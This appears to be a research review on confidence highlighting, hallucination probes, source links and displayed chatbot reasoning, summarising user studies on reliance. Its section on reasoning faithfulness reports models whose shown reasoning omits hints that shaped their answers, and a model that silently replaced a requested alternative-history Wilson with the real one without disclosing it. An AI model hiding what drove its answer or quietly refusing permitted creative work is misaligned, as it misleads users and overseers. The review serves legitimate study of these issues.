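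No one seems to have published a test of activation-to-text explanations with lay readers. The two main evaluations used language models and a few researchers as judges. In a first experiment, researchers could show people a text with its explanations, mark the recurring claims for half of the participants, and count how many false statements each group believed. To test claims about the model itself, they could use models trained to keep a secret word, as Bazzani and Mossing did in another test. Because the researchers would know the word, they could see whether readers found it and how often a confidently worded explanation led readers to a wrong one.

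## Confidence marks, sources and reasoning shown with chatbot answers

Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants to know whether to accept the answer, check it or reject it, and seldom wants an account of the model's activations. An interface can help by marking doubtful words, linking to sources or showing the model's reasoning.

### What a highlighted word means

Software can mark the words that a language model gave a low probability, with almost no extra computation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such marks on advice from GPT-4o. They coloured a token pink if its probability was below about 61% (a log probability of −0.5) and red if it was below about 37% (a log probability of −1).

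Suppose a user asks about her town's library and the chatbot replies, "The library opened in 1911 with money from Thomas Hale." If each word is one token, the figures might look like this:

| Word | Probability | Logarithm | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 45% | −0.80 | Pink |
| 1911 | 90% | −0.11 | None |
| Thomas | 30% | −1.20 | Red |
| Hale | 95% | −0.05 | None |

Suppose also that Hale did pay for the library, but that it opened in 1913. The only mistake is the date, which has no mark. The model may give the wrong date a high probability because many of the texts it learned from repeat the mistake. "Opened" is pink only because "was founded" would have fit just as well. "Thomas" is red because the sentence could have continued with "a local banker". "Hale" has no mark because few other surnames are likely after "Thomas", and it would still have none if Thomas Hale had not paid for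 the library. A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token next, which depends on the choice of wording and the preceding words as well as the facts.

A measure called semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording. The software has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely they spread over the groups:

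H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose five of ten answers contain "opened in 1911", four contain "was founded in 1911" and one contains "opened in 1913". Grouping the answers by wording gives an H of 0.94, but grouping them by meaning gives only 0.33. The lower figure correctly reflects that the model nearly always gives the same date, but that date is wrong.

### Probes that look for invented details

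In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations directly. They had language models write long factual answers, then had Claude search the web and label each detail as supported or not. The probes learned to predict these labels from the activation at each token, using the same kind of weighted sum as TalkTuner. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, because only part of the detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

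When the team planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The next table compares the probes with simpler signals on long answers from a large Llama model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked invented detail scores higher than a randomly picked true one, so guessing would give 0.5. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

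| Signal | AUC | Invented details caught when 10% of true ones get a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes had less of an advantage on short trivia answers. For a smaller Llama model, token entropy (0.94) did slightly better than the linear probe (0.92).

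Suppose a long answer contains 100 names, dates and citations, ten of them invented. The best probe would mark about seven of the ten and miss the other three. It would also mark nine of the 90 true details, so fewer than half of its 16 marks would be on real mistakes. If a better chatbot invented only two of the 100 details, about one in eight of the same probe's marks would be on a mistake, so its warnings become less believable as chatbots improve.

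The probes can also miss a false connection between two real things, such as a real judge and a case she never heard. Obeso and colleagues tried using the scores to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know", but when this reduced errors meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers. They do not consider the probes reliable enough for products.

A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text from another. An outside organisation could therefore check a commercial chatbot's answers by running them through an open model, without needing the provider to share its private activations. However, a small model may lack the knowledge needed to identify a larger model's true statements.

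### When warnings cost right answers

To test what people do with warnings, Bo's team gave 400 people two logic questions from a law-school admission test and two photographs of jars whose beans they had to count. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was right. Some participants saw the plain advice, and others saw it with coloured words, a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, or an argument that only implied an answer.

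These results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and bias (c), calculated from the published rates. A higher c means more reluctance to accept advice.

| Version | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
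| Coloured words | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Coloured words mostly made people more reluctant to accept advice. They rejected significantly more wrong advice. They also seem to have rejected more correct advice, although the fall in acceptance from 66% to 52% could be chance. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and they gained more confidence in their answers after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one.

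The trade-off is even clearer in the bean-jar estimates. With plain advice, when the advice would have helped, 91% of participants' estimates moved towards it, and when it would not have helped, 15% did not move towards it. When participants had to work out the suggested number themselves, these figures changed to 67% and 43%. Discrimination stayed about the same (0.30 and 0.26), so the extra effort only made people use the advice less.

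The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is surprising because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so people could not use it to tell which advice to reject. It may have prompted them to reread the question, which contained everything they needed. But the result is fragile because it was one of several comparisons (p = 0.04), rests on only two questions, and did not recur with the jars, where checking is much harder. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a permanent warning.

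*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on inaccurate chatbot answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. Like the red warning about odd apartments, descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

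### Marks as a reason to check

A warning can reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance only if it is much more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, the warning must be nine times as likely to appear on a wrong answer for rejecting every marked answer to break even, the same ratio as for overriding advice. A permanent disclaimer has a ratio of one because it appears on every answer. In the test on long answers, the ratio was about three for token entropy and seven for the best probe. If 90% of the details were true, someone who rejected every detail the probe marked would discard nine true details for every seven invented ones.

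The same marks are more useful for choosing which details to check. Looking up the 16 marked details would uncover seven of the ten inventions, while finding seven by checking details at random would take about 70 searches. A mark can help even if the detail is probably true, as long as it shows where a search is most likely to be worthwhile and the search is easy enough that people will do it.

People also respond to confidence figures that don't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment, an AI system judged claims true or false and displayed its certainty. The researchers balanced the eight claims so that high certainty was no more common for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones. Participants still used the verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. Designers should therefore know how often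 answers with a given percentage are right before displaying that percentage.

### Explanations and sources

Links to sources make answers easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared these links with explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations here are the supporting details that chatbots routinely add to an answer, whether or not those details match how the model arrived at it.

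Participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right on half of them. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each chatbot answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The last two columns of the table combine the published rates to estimate how often people would be right with a chatbot of a given accuracy, if they behaved as they did in the study.

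| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People right if chatbot is right 50% of the time | People right if chatbot is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. However, if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time, people get more questions right with both features than with sources alone, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. A company with such a chatbot would therefore keep the explanations if it measured only average accuracy.

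Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who chose to click may simply have been more careful. Even they usually got these questions wrong, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources. Such sources could make a wrong answer look better supported without giving readers a way to catch the error.

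People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In the wrong answer about Brazil, the chatbot began with "yes" but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so some of the difference may come from the questions. The researchers suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. An advantage over colouring improbable words is that readers can confirm a contradiction from the text itself.

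### Evidence on the same screen

*Show me the evidence* let its 208 participants open two documents next to the AI's verdict on each claim, without having to follow a link. Participants had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Of them, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

| Version | Correct verdicts used | Incorrect verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
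| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the three versions could be chance. Participants discriminated fairly well in all three, in contrast to Kim's results. The explanations quoted the documents, so people could compare the two, and one participant reported spotting "errors in the AI's logic" this way. But everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed. Choosing to do more research is also easier than rejecting an answer and giving another.

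The explanations reduced how often people opened all the documents, from 83% of the time to between 55% and 57%. This did no visible harm here, but a misleading summary could do more damage if people no longer read the documents it summarises. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics.

### How faithful displayed reasoning is

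Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. In interviews that Kim's team held before their experiment, at least nine of 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations this way to some extent, especially when the explanations were laid out in steps or came with sources.

Researchers test whether a model's displayed reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. For example, they follow a trigonometry problem with "the answer is 4" and check whether the model adopts the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A student who writes "I think it's 4" may therefore receive a derivation of 4 that doesn't mention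 that her guess influenced it. She can test for this by asking again in a new conversation without the guess.

Another test deletes one step of the reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 advanced models. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps in sentiment and mathematics tasks were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since a model may be able to redo simple arithmetic without writing it down. Still, the results vary too much for users to assume that the reasoning they see determined the answer.

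*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. However, it also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem.

Reasoning can also mislead by omission in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a request for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and nothing in its reasoning showed that it was overriding the request.

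As with the highlighted routes through the mazes, people need to be able to check the steps in a chatbot's reasoning to decide whether to accept its answer. In practice, this means noticing when a step is missing or wrong.

### What readers notice in it

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one picture each, with a description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers had planted such errors in some of the reasoning, and asked each person whether the reasoning they saw contained one.

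| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People were worst at noticing omissions, which were also the most common error the team found in the reasoning of six models. Omissions barely reduced people's agreement with the verdict. The question prompted people to look for errors, so they probably notice fewer when they just want an answer.

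Wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" made people less likely to report an error than neutral wording did. The estimated effect would lower a detection rate of 50% to about 38%. Trust and agreement were the same with both kinds of wording, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem. People who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the system more and to report fewer errors in its reasoning.

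Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of showing reasoning on problems that readers could follow but usually couldn't solve. They showed high-school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. Each version had 25 participants, and d′ is again calculated from the published rates.

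| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' data, full reasoning improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did, although they conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved it. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The two-sided arguments were the best at exposing wrong answers, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference from the plain answer could easily be chance. Two-sided arguments deserve a larger trial,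 especially since weighing evidence for and against a diagnosis was among the few things that seemed to protect clinicians from bad advice.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. When they thought it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning may have been a sign of a wrong answer. A company that made the reasoning read equally well for every answer might remove one of the few cues readers had.

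### What chatbots display in 2026

Palod's team reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the reasoning rather than the original text. A summary is quicker to read, but summarizing adds another stage at which a doubtful step can disappear. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, so ordinary users have no established way to inspect them.

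Chatbots now commonly link to sources, some automatically and others only on request. A few products show the evidence in the same window as the answer. *Show me the evidence* mentions two examples, Google Gemini's "Double-check response" feature and Consensus, a tool for knowledge-intensive searches. The experiments support this approach, provided the evidence is sound.

Marks on individual words are less common in products. Blanchard and colleagues think organisations are unlikely to add them to their own chatbots, and that a general warning is the easiest measure to adopt. But such a warning may give the organisation little legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.
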